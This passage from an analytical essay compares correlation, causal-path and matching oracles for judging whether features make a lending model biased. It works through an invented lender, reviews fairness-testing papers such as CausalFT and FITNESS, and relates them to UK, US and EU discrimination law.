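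When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman and her counterpart to the groups of 15, the test found 420 cases, including all 376 women whose counterparts got a different decision. The other 44 women got the same decision as their counterparts, but their neighbours were treated differently from their counterparts' neighbours. Alvarez and Ruggieri have in mind a bank that refuses both a woman and her counterpart, where the counterpart only just misses the cut-off and most of the men around him get loans.

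In each of their five examples, however, the bank refused nobody in the counterpart's group, so it approved the counterpart and must have approved the woman too. The bank approved one of these women while refusing three quarters of her group. Her case may be evidence of a pattern, but she cannot complain that the bank refused her.

The woman whom the paper uses to introduce the method isn't a clear victim either. She earns $35,000, and her male counterpart earns $50,796 and has a balance of $13,852. He reaches about $120,000 under the bank's rule, far below the $225,000 he needs.

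The confidence intervals can also understate the uncertainty. If the bank refuses all 16 people in one group and nobody in the other, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 32 people are too few to justify that certainty. The intervals also don't account for errors in the causal equations. In this experiment the equations were correct, because Alvarez and Ruggieri used them to create the data. They describe the causal model as an agreed view of the problem, which may not be the only one or the right one.

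### Moving the data or the background causes

Some significance tests use optimal transport without pairing individuals. The tests in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) and *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) calculate how far the test data would have to move for a classifier to meet a chosen definition of group fairness. If the distance is larger than sampling error would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is fair. The smallest such move can also show which changes in people's features would remove the gap. These tests help separate a real gap from a chance one, but they don't establish that any two people are comparable.

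More recently, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) proposed moving background causes instead of people. Their paper, *Transporting the Past*, studies backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every causal mechanism intact and trace a change back to what must have been different beforehand. In their example, one stop signal controls two production lines, and both have stopped. We want to know whether line B would have kept running if line A had. If someone had forced line A to run, the signal would still have been on and line B would still have stopped. Under backtracking, line A could have kept running only if the signal had been off, so line B would have kept running too.

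Several combinations of background causes can usually explain what happened. Liu and colleagues take the probabilities of these combinations and use transport to find the smallest change that makes the alternative event happen.

Backtracking adds little for a change of sex or race if nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute. The smallest change is then to alter the attribute itself, which gives the same answer as setting it directly. Backtracking matters more for a feature such as a postcode. If we suppose that a family had lived in the north, backtracking may also change their race and therefore their income. A lender that ignores postcodes could then appear to use them.

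Liu and colleagues assume that the tester already knows the causal graph, its equations and the probabilities of the background causes. They call the preference for the smallest change a modelling choice. The result depends on how one measures distance between background causes, much as FlipTest's result depends on how one measures distance between people.

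## Where the three oracles disagree

So far each oracle has had its own examples, which makes it hard to see how much the oracles themselves disagree. To compare them, we can run all three tests on an invented lender, since we know exactly how it decides.

The lender has three scores for each applicant: a postcode score Z, an income score I and a hobby score H, based on a question about how people spend their weekends. Each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the three are unrelated within each group. In group 0, every score averages 0. In group 1, the averages are 1 for Z, 0.5 for I and 1 for H. The lender approves an applicant if

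Z + I > 1

It never reads H or the applicant's group. It approves 24.0% of group 0 and 63.8% of group 1, a gap of 0.398.

### One lender, three answers

The correlation oracle flags all three scores. The slope that LTDD tests is the difference between the groups' averages, which is 1 for Z and H and 0.5 for I. With 100 people from each group, the standard error is about 0.14, so the test would flag Z and H practically every time and I about 94% of the time.

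For the path oracle, we assume that group membership causes the differences in scores. The graph has arrows from group to all three scores, but only Z and I have arrows to the loan. If group 0 had group 1's postcode scores, the lender would approve 50.0% of them, so the effect through Z is 0.260. If they had group 1's incomes instead, it would approve 36.2%, so the effect through I is 0.122. The effect through H is zero.

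As in the town example, the separate effects don't add up to the gap. They total 0.382, which is 0.016 short. The sum leaves out the 13.8% of group 0 who would need both changes to get a loan, but it double-counts the 12.2% who would get one with either change alone.

If the tester considers income justified, only the postcode score is biased. If neither is justified, both are.

The matching oracle turns group 0 into group 1 with the smallest overall change, adding 1 to everyone's Z, 0.5 to their I and 1 to their H. An applicant with Z = 0.2, I = 0.3 and H = −0.4 has a counterpart with Z = 1.2, I = 0.8 and H = 0.6. The lender refuses the applicant, whose Z and I add up to 0.5, and approves the counterpart, whose total is 2. The same happens to 39.8% of group 0, and the reverse happens to nobody.

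Everyone in the flipset differs from their counterpart by the same amounts, so FlipTest's transparency report gives mean differences of −1 for Z, −0.5 for I and −1 for H, and a mean sign of −1 for all three. By mean difference, the unused hobby score ranks level with the postcode score and above income.

Errors in the map can't explain this ranking. If group membership shifts everyone's scores by the same amounts, each counterpart is exactly the person the applicant would have been in group 1. Even with these correct matches, the matching oracle flags a feature that played no part in the applicants' refusals.

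The correlation and matching oracles both flag H as suspect, but their results count as only one piece of evidence because the slope and the mean difference are the same number here, apart from the sign.

Galhotra and colleagues, in their work on feature selection, object that methods based on correlation fail to capture causal relationships. The hobby score (H) is a good example, but a tester doesn't need a causal graph to rule it out as a source of the gap. With groups of equal size, randomising one column at a time gives influences on the gap of zero for H, 0.268 for Z and 0.130 for I, which add up to the whole gap. These results show which features the lender uses, but not whether it is entitled to use them.

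The choice of oracle would change what the lender does next. If it keeps its rule but subtracts the group average from every score, as LTDD would, it approves 24.0% of both groups. If it adjusts only the postcode score, because it considers income justified, it approves 24.0% of group 0 and 36.2% of group 1. If it deletes the hobby score, no decision changes.

### Equal averages, different spreads

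Suppose another lender uses a single score. It averages 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The lender approves anyone who scores above 1, which is 15.9% of group 0 and 30.9% of group 1. The gap in approval rates is 0.150, but the slope is zero, so there is no effect for LTDD's test to detect at any sample size.

A Pearson correlation, the most common measure of correlation, would miss it too, because it measures only linear correlation (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*). A tester could catch the difference by comparing the average squared score, which is 1 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. The problem is therefore the slope test, not the general idea of looking for an association.

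If group membership causes the difference in spread, the path oracle attributes the whole 0.150 to the score, but only if it uses the full distributions. A path analysis based on linear equations would multiply the slope by the score's weight and get zero.

The matching oracle pairs each person in group 0 with someone in group 1 who has twice their score. The people who flip are those with scores between 0.5 and 1, who make up 15.0% of group 0 and score on average 0.73 less than their counterparts. Subtracting the average difference for the whole group, as De Lara and colleagues propose, doesn't change this gap, because that average is zero.

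With the same data, a lower cut-off can remove the gap or reverse it. At a cut-off of 0, the lender approves half of each group. At −1, it approves 84.1% of group 0 and 69.1% of group 1. A test of the data alone gives the same result whatever the cut-off.

### A common cause of group and features

In the first example, we assumed that belonging to group 1 raised people's scores. Suppose instead that the groups are two religions, and that people's birthplace determines both their religion and their typical scores, as in the earlier example of regions and schools.

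The data would be identical in both cases. The correlation oracle would still flag all three scores, and the matching oracle would return the same flipset. But the path oracle would now return an effect of zero through every feature, and the whole gap of 0.398 would be spurious in Plečko and Bareinboim's sense.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that an association alone can't distinguish a cause from a common cause. So a data set containing only group, Z, I, H and the loan can't show whether these features carry an effect of group membership. The tester needs other knowledge, such as how people come to belong to each group.

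The tester never sees how the lender would have treated people if they had belonged to the other group. If the groups are the same size and the tester assumes nothing about hidden causes, the total effect of group membership could therefore be anywhere from −0.301 to 0.699.

The table shows the verdicts on each feature.

| Feature | Does the model use it? | Correlation oracle (slope) | Path oracle | Matching oracle |
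|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode score Z | Yes | Biased (1) | Biased unless justified (0.260) | Joint top suspect |
| Income score I | Yes | Biased (0.5) | Biased unless justified (0.122) | Lowest by mean difference |
| Hobby score H | No | Biased (1) | Not biased (0) | Joint top suspect |
| Score with equal averages and different spreads | Yes | Not biased (0) | Biased unless justified (0.150) | Suspect |
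| Z, I and H with a common cause | Only Z and I | All biased | None biased | Same as in the first three rows |

### CausalFT: choosing a partner feature

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) reports experiments on real data that compared causal and correlational ways of ranking features, though for a narrower purpose. The aim was to help test generators, programs that search for unfair decisions. A typical generator takes two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute, changes their other features in the same way, and runs the model on both. If the decisions differ, it has found a fault.

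Du and Chen noticed that one other feature often interacts strongly with the sensitive attribute. In a neural network trained on the Adult census data, for example, the effect of age on the prediction depended on marital status much more than on education. Their tool, CausalFT, looks for such a partner feature and uses it to guide the search:

1. It learns a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM, the algorithm that relies on noise not following a bell curve.
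2. It scores each feature that the sensitive attribute affects directly, and picks the one with the highest score as the partner.
3. It builds pairs of applicants who can differ in both the sensitive attribute and the partner. The generator then changes only the remaining features.
4. It looks in the real test data for someone who differs from an invented applicant only in the sensitive attribute. This ensures that every fault it counts meets the usual definition.

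For instance, CausalFT produced a separated man and a married woman who were otherwise identical. This pair doesn't count as a fault, because they differ in marital status as well as sex. CausalFT then found a married man in the test data who differed from the woman only in sex, and the model gave them different predictions.

Du and Chen added CausalFT to each of six generators and tested them with four models, three measures and 18 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, for a total of 1,296 cases. This significantly improved the result in 1,209 of them, or 93%.

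### The correlational rival

To check whether causality mattered, Du and Chen replaced the causal ranking with one from FairRF, Zhao and colleagues' method, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

FairRF was meant for a different problem, where the data doesn't include the sensitive attribute. A bank that doesn't record race can't measure a racial gap in its decisions, but it may know that some of its columns are related to race. FairRF trains a model to predict well while keeping its predictions uncorrelated with those columns. Zhao and colleagues get the list of columns from experts, and the method learns how much weight to give each one.

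They prove that this limits the correlation between the predictions and the hidden attribute. If a feature has a correlation of r with the attribute and none with the predictions, then

|correlation between attribute and predictions| ≤ √(1 − r²)

This limit is weak unless r is close to 1. In the invented loan data, with groups of equal size, the postcode score correlates with group at 0.447, so the limit is 0.894. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives a limit of 0.14. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are usually loose.

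A related feature can do better than the limit suggests. The hobby score, H, is connected to the invented lender's decisions only through group. If a lender made its approvals uncorrelated with H without using H, it would close the gap completely. The correlation oracle wrongly attributes the gap to H, but the same correlation makes H useful to a bank that doesn't know its applicants' groups.

CausalFT did significantly better than the correlational ranking in 831 of the 1,296 cases (64%) and about the same in 432. The correlational ranking presumably did better in the remaining 33 cases (about 3%).

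The 64% figure understates the result. For six of the 18 combinations, both rankings gave the same partner, so the results had to be the same. Six generators, four models and three measures make 72 cases per combination, so those six combinations account for 432 cases. In the other 864 cases, where the rankings gave different partners, the causal ranking therefore won 831 times, or 96%.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Partner chosen by causal ranking | Partner chosen by correlational ranking |
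|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Relationship | Type of employer |
| Adult, race | Native country | Education |
| Adult, age | Marital status | Marital status |
| Dutch census, sex | Current economic activity | Current economic activity |
| Law school, race | LSAT score | Class rank in the third year |
| German credit, age | Number of existing credits | Length of the loan |

The margins were often small. One test used the generator NeuronFair and a five-layer neural network on the German credit records, with age as the sensitive attribute. With the causal partner, 31.0% of the samples were faults, compared with 29.5% with the correlational one. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a six-layer network, the figures were 36.5% and 33.9%. Without a partner, NeuronFair's figure on Adult was 35.1%, so using the correlational partner was worse than using none. Results varied so little between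 runs that even small differences were statistically significant.

Du and Chen's largest reported gain over using no partner is 420 extra faults in 10,000 samples, on the Dutch census with sex as the attribute. The correlational ranking gave the same partner there, so using it would have found the extra faults too.

### How much of the win is due to causality

FairRF's correlational ranking was odd. In the Adult data, the relationship column distinguishes husbands from wives, so it is hard to think of a column more closely associated with sex. A simple test of association would almost certainly have ranked it above type of employer. FairRF multiplies correlations by weights that it learns while training a model, and those weights probably explain why it ranked type of employer higher. Du and Chen therefore beat FairRF's ranking, but not necessarily the correlation oracle.

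The causal ranking took between 8 and 78 seconds, up to 400 seconds less than FairRF, because FairRF has to train a support vector machine. Running a regression for each column would also avoid that step.

Du and Chen also mention that FairRF often chose partners with many possible values, which left the generator with fewer combinations to explore. This, rather than the causal graph, may explain some of the difference.

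Nor is the causal score the effect along a path. For a sensitive attribute s and a feature f, it is

strength of the arrow from s to f × average of |P(outcome | do(s)) − P(outcome | do(f))|

The average is over the values of s and f. This score compares the result of setting s with the result of setting f, which a path-specific effect does not do. It is zero if the two always have the same effect on the outcome.

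The score may also depend on units. In the law-school data, the LSAT feature scored 4.75 and the next feature 2.29. An average difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the strength of the arrow must account for most of the 4.75. That strength would change with the LSAT's scale unless Du and Chen standardised the features first.

To check their graphs, Du and Chen resampled the data 1,000 times and counted how many arrows changed. LiNGAM's graphs differed by 1.6 arrows on average, compared with 2.1 for PC and 2.6 for GES. LiNGAM is therefore more consistent than the other two, but its graphs can still be wrong. In its graph of the Adult data, for example, age influences sex through marital status. A graph can evidently help a generator find faults even if some of its arrows are absurd.

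### What counts as a fault

For individuals, CausalFT counts a fault only when changing the sensitive attribute alone changes the decision. The partner feature helps the generator find these cases, but it has the same value for both people in the final pair. A high count is therefore evidence that the model uses the sensitive attribute, not that the partner feature is biased.

The invented lender never uses group, so every generator, with or without a partner, would find no faults in it. FlipTest would find that 39.8% of group 0 have a counterpart who gets a different decision. The number of faults depends on what the tester chose to count, so it can't show that the choice was right. A test that paired people at random would find even more faults than FlipTest, because it would add flips in the other direction, but that wouldn't make its definition of a fault better.

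Du and Chen's other two measures are the gaps between groups in favourable predictions and in true positive rates. Du and Chen calculate both on generated samples and treat a larger gap as a better result. But if the generator produced rich men and poor women, any model that uses income would show a large gap, regardless of the gap among real applicants. The true positive rate also requires a correct answer for each person, and generated applicants have no recorded outcomes.

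Du and Chen also retrained the models on what the tests had found. The share of faults fell by up to 29 percentage points, while accuracy fell by up to 5.8 points. Retraining is useful to a developer who wants the model to stop reacting to sex. The result doesn't help us choose between the oracles, because Du and Chen again measured success by a drop in flips.

An experimenter could compare the oracles more directly by building models with known weights and checking which features each oracle flags, as Black and colleagues did for FlipTest by planting a bias. This would show how well each oracle detects the features a model uses, but not whether using them is unfair, because the experimenter would have to decide that when planting the bias.

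### Whether removing a feature has a stable effect

Monjezi and colleagues examine the fairness advice given to developers, such as to drop the sensitive attribute or keep as many other features as possible. They ask whether advice that works on one data set would still work if the causal graph behind the data were slightly different.

Their tool learns a causal graph that leaves some arrows undirected, and lists every way of directing them. For each resulting graph, it estimates the strength of the arrows and generates new data. It then trains models with and without the advice and measures the change in the gap between groups in true positive rates. If the gap shrinks on one data set and grows on another, the advice isn't robust. (Their printed formula divides by everyone in a group, instead of only those with a favourable label, which may be a slip.)

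On Adult, the GES algorithm left two edges undirected, which gives four possible graphs. In one of them, sex affects occupation. When Monjezi and colleagues dropped working hours and marital status from data generated by this graph, the gap grew by 0.15, but when they dropped education, relationship and age, it shrank by as much as 0.13. In another graph, occupation affects sex, which they interpret as jobs shaping how society sees gender. On data from this graph, the gap shrank whichever features they dropped.

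Dropping the sensitive attribute gave mixed results too. With a decision tree on Adult, it increased the gap by 0.06 on one generated data set and reduced it by 0.06 on another. (The paper's text describes a larger reversal, from −0.13 to +0.09, but the main table of results doesn't show it for Adult.)

Graphs that differ only in which way their undirected arrows point should be able to produce the same data, as both explanations of the invented loan data did. The same training method would then produce the same model, and removing a feature would have the same effect, so the direction of such an arrow would not determine whether the removal is fair.

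The generated data sets differ for other reasons. Monjezi and colleagues use simple formulas, such as a linear equation for working hours, which can fit better with an arrow in one direction than in the other. They also draw 1,000 sets of arrow strengths for each graph. In some of the contradictions they found, the two graphs were identical and only the strengths differed. In one such case, with logistic regression on the Portuguese bank data, a routine that keeps only the features most closely related to the outcome increased the gap by 0.29 on one generated data set and reduced it by 0.01 on the other.

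The generated people weren't always realistic, either. The tool rejects anyone too unlike the real records. It kept an average of 40% to 53% of them on the Adult dataset, depending on the algorithm, and less than a fifth on a dataset of 297 heart patients.

The experiments show that the benefit of removing a feature can depend on fairly small changes in the data. On the original data sets, following the same advice changed the gap by no more than 0.09 in either direction, so a developer who tested only those would probably think the advice safer than it is. Two methods that adjust a finished model's decisions were also fragile. One was robust in 5 of 15 cases and the other in 2.

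These results don't favour any of the three oracles, because Monjezi and colleagues never ask which feature is biased. They also assume no hidden common causes, which excludes the case where the path oracle disagrees most with the other two.

### FITNESS

*FITNESS* (2023) presents a repair method of the same name. The method estimates the causal effect of the sensitive attribute on the label, then changes the sex and label of some training records to bring that effect close to zero. It doesn't rank the other features or identify which of them are biased.

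To calculate the effect, the method relies on an adjustment formula:

P(label | do(sex)) = Σ P(label | sex, other factors) × P(other factors)

The sum runs over every combination of the other factors, which the paper defines as all features and influences apart from the sensitive attribute. The formula therefore holds postcode and income fixed while sex changes, so it measures only the direct effect of sex. At the invented lender, men and women with the same postcode and income have the same chance of approval. A tester who adjusted for both factors would find a causal effect of zero and count the lender's records as unbiased, despite the gap of 0.398.

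A search algorithm sets the share of records that the method changes. It tests different shares, looking for the best combination of four measures: accuracy, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The experiments measure fairness with the last two and with the gap in favourable predictions, which the search doesn't use.

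The experiments compared *FITNESS* with seven other repairs, but not with LTDD, on four data sets and three types of model. *FITNESS* improved fairness in all 18 combinations of task and model, while the best of the others, MAAT, did so in 94%. The table gives results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute. One of the seven other repairs, xFAIR, is FairMask under an earlier name.

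| Method | Gap in favourable predictions | Average gap in error rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| FITNESS | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fairway | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| xFAIR | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

FITNESS was best, or joint best, on the two measures that its search uses, but Fairway and xFAIR did better on the third, which the search doesn't use. With logistic regression on the same task, three of the other methods also had a smaller gap in favourable predictions than FITNESS. On the German credit records, however, FITNESS led on all three measures.

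The search alone could have produced these gains. The experiments vary how much weight the search gives to fairness and to performance, but they don't include a version of the method without the causal step.

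## What discrimination law requires to be shown about a feature

Researchers on both sides of the disagreement about causal tests say that the law supports them. Zhang and colleagues treat direct and indirect discrimination as causal effects of the sensitive attribute. Black and colleagues say that indirect discrimination in Britain and its American equivalent, disparate impact, do not require a causal relationship with the protected status. They conclude that a test based on counterfactual fairness may miss discrimination that people could sue over.

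Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination and disparate impact concern rules that apply to everyone but put one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason.

A court could ask whether a rule caused a group's disadvantage, and also why the group does worse under that rule. For a lender that uses postcodes, the first answer depends on how postcodes affect its decisions, and the second depends on why people of different races live in different places. The path oracle needs both answers because it follows an effect all the way from race to the loan decision.

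### A test nobody could explain

The UK Supreme Court considered both questions in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017) reproduces Lady Hale's judgment in full. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. For reasons nobody knew, the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was only 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and the rate for people aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger people.

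The Court of Appeal had ruled that the 49 claimants must prove the reason for the lower pass rates. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale pointed out that no British definition of indirect discrimination since 1975 had required an explanation of why a group was at a disadvantage. For example, women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, and there is no generally accepted explanation. A job that required a high grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

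Claimants have to show that the practice caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves. The Home Office could therefore defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed because they didn't prepare or arrived late. Lady Hale accepted that claimants commonly use statistics to prove a group's disadvantage, but noted that a correlation is not a causal link.

Indirect discrimination in Britain requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage. Black and colleagues are right that it doesn't require proof that race or age caused the result. Direct discrimination requires a characteristic such as race or age to be the reason for the treatment, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measure.

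The claimants in Essop challenged the whole test and didn't have to identify which questions caused the disparity. By the same reasoning, someone refused a loan could challenge a bank's whole model without showing which of its features is biased.

### The chaplains' pay

The court decided a second case in the same judgment. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain under a pay scale that rewarded length of service. Before 2002, the Prison Service employed no salaried Muslim chaplains, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners. In April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811.

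The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because the gap resulted from their later start dates, which were not peculiar to them as Muslims. Lady Hale replied that being a woman does not require doing most of a family's caring either, yet courts accept that length-of-service rules can disadvantage women who take career breaks. The reason for a disadvantage can be genetic, social or a traditional employment practice, and it need not be unlawful or under the employer's control.

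This makes the law broader than the path oracle. In the earlier example, birthplace affects both religion and scores, but religion doesn't cause the scores, so the path oracle finds no effect of religion through any feature. A British claimant wouldn't have to rule out birthplace as the explanation, because the lender's rule would still disadvantage one religion.

An employment appeal tribunal had also tried to compare only chaplains employed since 2002. The pay gap would then largely disappear, because chaplains who started on the same date with the same appraisals earned the same. The Supreme Court insisted on comparing everyone the pay scale affected. A tester who compares only people with the same value of a disputed feature repeats the tribunal's mistake, because that comparison removes the feature's effect.

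Mr Naeem still lost his appeal, because the original employment tribunal had found the pay scale justified.

### Robust causality in the United States

American plaintiffs may have to prove more. In the leading case, the US Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a nonprofit accused Texas of giving too many housing tax credits to developments in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Between 1999 and 2008, the state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly homes in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

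The court held, by five votes to four, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But it said a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for racial disparities "they did not create".

What counts as creating a disparity is unclear. When the lender that looks only at income approves 70% of one group and 30% of the other, its rule produces the gap in loans but not the gap in incomes. Testing the model is enough if the plaintiff has to explain only the gap in loans, but almost no plaintiff could win if the lender must also be responsible for the gap in incomes.

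Lower courts have applied the requirement strictly. When the Texas case went back for a new decision, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas applied what it called a "more onerous" burden of proof, and the claim failed (*Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs*). The same nonprofit later sued the owners and managers of Dallas-area apartments that refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that suit because the complaint didn't allege enough facts to show robust causation (Justia, *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019). In *Pleading for Housing Justice*, Morris-Sammons (2025) argues that the requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation when they assess its present effects.

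### Features that stand in for a protected trait

Some features are so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using them counts as direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. At the time, women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. Lady Hale cites the case to show that a criterion corresponding exactly to sex is a proxy for it, and that the council's motive doesn't matter.

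A test for proxies could easily miss pension status as a proxy for sex. Suppose half the swimmers were men and half were women, with ages spread evenly between 20 and 80. A third of the women and a quarter of the men would have reached pensionable age. On the measure of association that Datta and colleagues use, pension status and sex would score only 0.003, compared with 0.16 for race and postcode in the earlier town, because pension status matches sex exactly only among people aged 60 to 64.

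A tester who changed the sex column but left pension status alone would also find nothing. The tester has to let pension status change with sex, as in a causal test, and then the result changes for everyone aged 60 to 64. Nobody could dispute the causal link from sex to pension status, because legislation created it.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about treatment by district, which is similar to a model using postcode as a feature. An electricity company in Bulgaria placed meters six to seven metres above the ground in mostly Roma districts, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The court said this was direct discrimination if the company did it because most residents were Roma, even though other people lived there too. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. Correlation, causal paths and matched pairs can't show why a company chose a feature, so a claimant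 alleging direct discrimination would need other evidence, such as the company's own statements about Roma customers.

The woman who brought that case ran a business in one of the districts and wasn't Roma, but the court held that the law still protected her. All three oracles would put her in the favoured group, because they classify people by each person's own ethnicity.

### Justification

A defendant can usually justify indirect discrimination. In Britain, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Under the American housing regulation that the Supreme Court described in 2015, the defendant had to prove that the practice was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The plaintiff could still win by showing that another practice would serve this interest with a less discriminatory effect. American employers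 have a similar defence, called business necessity.

This plays the same role as the label "justified" in the path oracle. But the tester applies that label to a feature before calculating anything, whereas a court considers how the defendant used the feature. For example, chaplains originally took 17 years to reach the top of their pay scale, although the tribunal found that new chaplains needed at most six years to reach the required professional standard. Lady Hale said that rewarding length of service gets harder to justify the longer it takes others to catch up. A tester who labelled length of service as justified would pass both a six-year scale and a 17-year scale.

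None of the oracles includes a search for alternatives. The invented lender in the previous section adds a postcode score to an income score and approves 24.0% of one group and 63.8% of the other. If the groups are the same size, the lender could ignore postcodes and approve the same number of people by requiring an income score above about 0.41. It would then approve 34% of one group and 54% of the other, which halves the gap. If income alone predicted repayment about as well, the lender would struggle to defend its use of postcodes. An oracle might help identify which column to drop, but someone would still have to build the alternative model and measure its accuracy.

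### American policy since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones. It describes the doctrine as creating a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes in certain circumstances. That description is hard to reconcile with the 2015 judgment, under which a difference in outcomes isn't enough to establish liability.

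The order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, but they can expect less help from the federal government.

The rules for other loans have changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that took effect on July 21, 2026, and CFPB (2026) calls it a clarification of the obligations in the Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the rule removes references to an "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act.

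Two civil rights and community groups sued over the rule in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the bureau's reading survives, a lender that uses a postcode without intending to discriminate would break the Act only if its conduct counted as disparate treatment. Evidence about why the lender chose the postcode would then matter more than any measure of the postcode's effect.

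### The EU AI Act

European law is slowly moving towards more testing. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include many that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

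These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 10 doesn't prescribe a test for deciding whether a feature makes a model unfair. A correlation test is an obvious place to start because the duty concerns data, but it is unsettled whether a provider can meet the duty with that test alone.

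### What each test could prove in court

The table lists each point that a claimant or a lender may have to prove and the most useful kind of test for it. Not every legal system requires proof of every point.

| Point to prove | Useful evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used race itself | Decisions that change when the tester changes only race | Whether it chose another feature because of race |
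| The model disadvantages a group | The gap in approval rates among everyone affected | Which feature is responsible |
| A feature causes the disadvantage | A smaller gap after randomising that feature | Why the groups differ on it |
| The feature harmed this applicant | A different decision when the tester changes her value | Which value to compare hers with |
| The lender has a good reason | Evidence that the feature predicts repayment | Whether the benefit outweighs the harm |
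| The lender had a better option | Another model with a smaller gap and similar accuracy | How much accuracy a lender must give up |

The correlation oracle helps mainly at the start of a case. It can show that a rule based on a feature would probably affect one group more, as a minimum height requirement affects women. But it would also flag the unused hobby score.

British claimants do not need the information that the path oracle provides. It may be more useful in an American court that wants to know which part of a disparity comes from the defendant's policy. The defendant could then challenge every arrow in the causal graph, and the plaintiff would have to defend them.

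FlipTest's pairs do not fit well with British law on either direct or indirect discrimination. A direct discrimination claim compares people whose circumstances do not differ materially, but a woman's male counterpart in FlipTest may have worked longer hours or earned more. An indirect discrimination claim compares the whole affected groups, which requires only their approval rates, so pairs are unnecessary. A flipset could still help a claimant's lawyer identify which women a model treats badly. Black and colleagues accept that a business necessity may justify the differences FlipTest finds.

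None of these judgments concerned a machine-learning model. They leave open whether the practice a claimant must identify is the whole model, one feature or the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. If it is the whole model, the claimant needs only the gap in approval rates to begin her case, but if it is one feature, she needs access to the model, which the lender controls.
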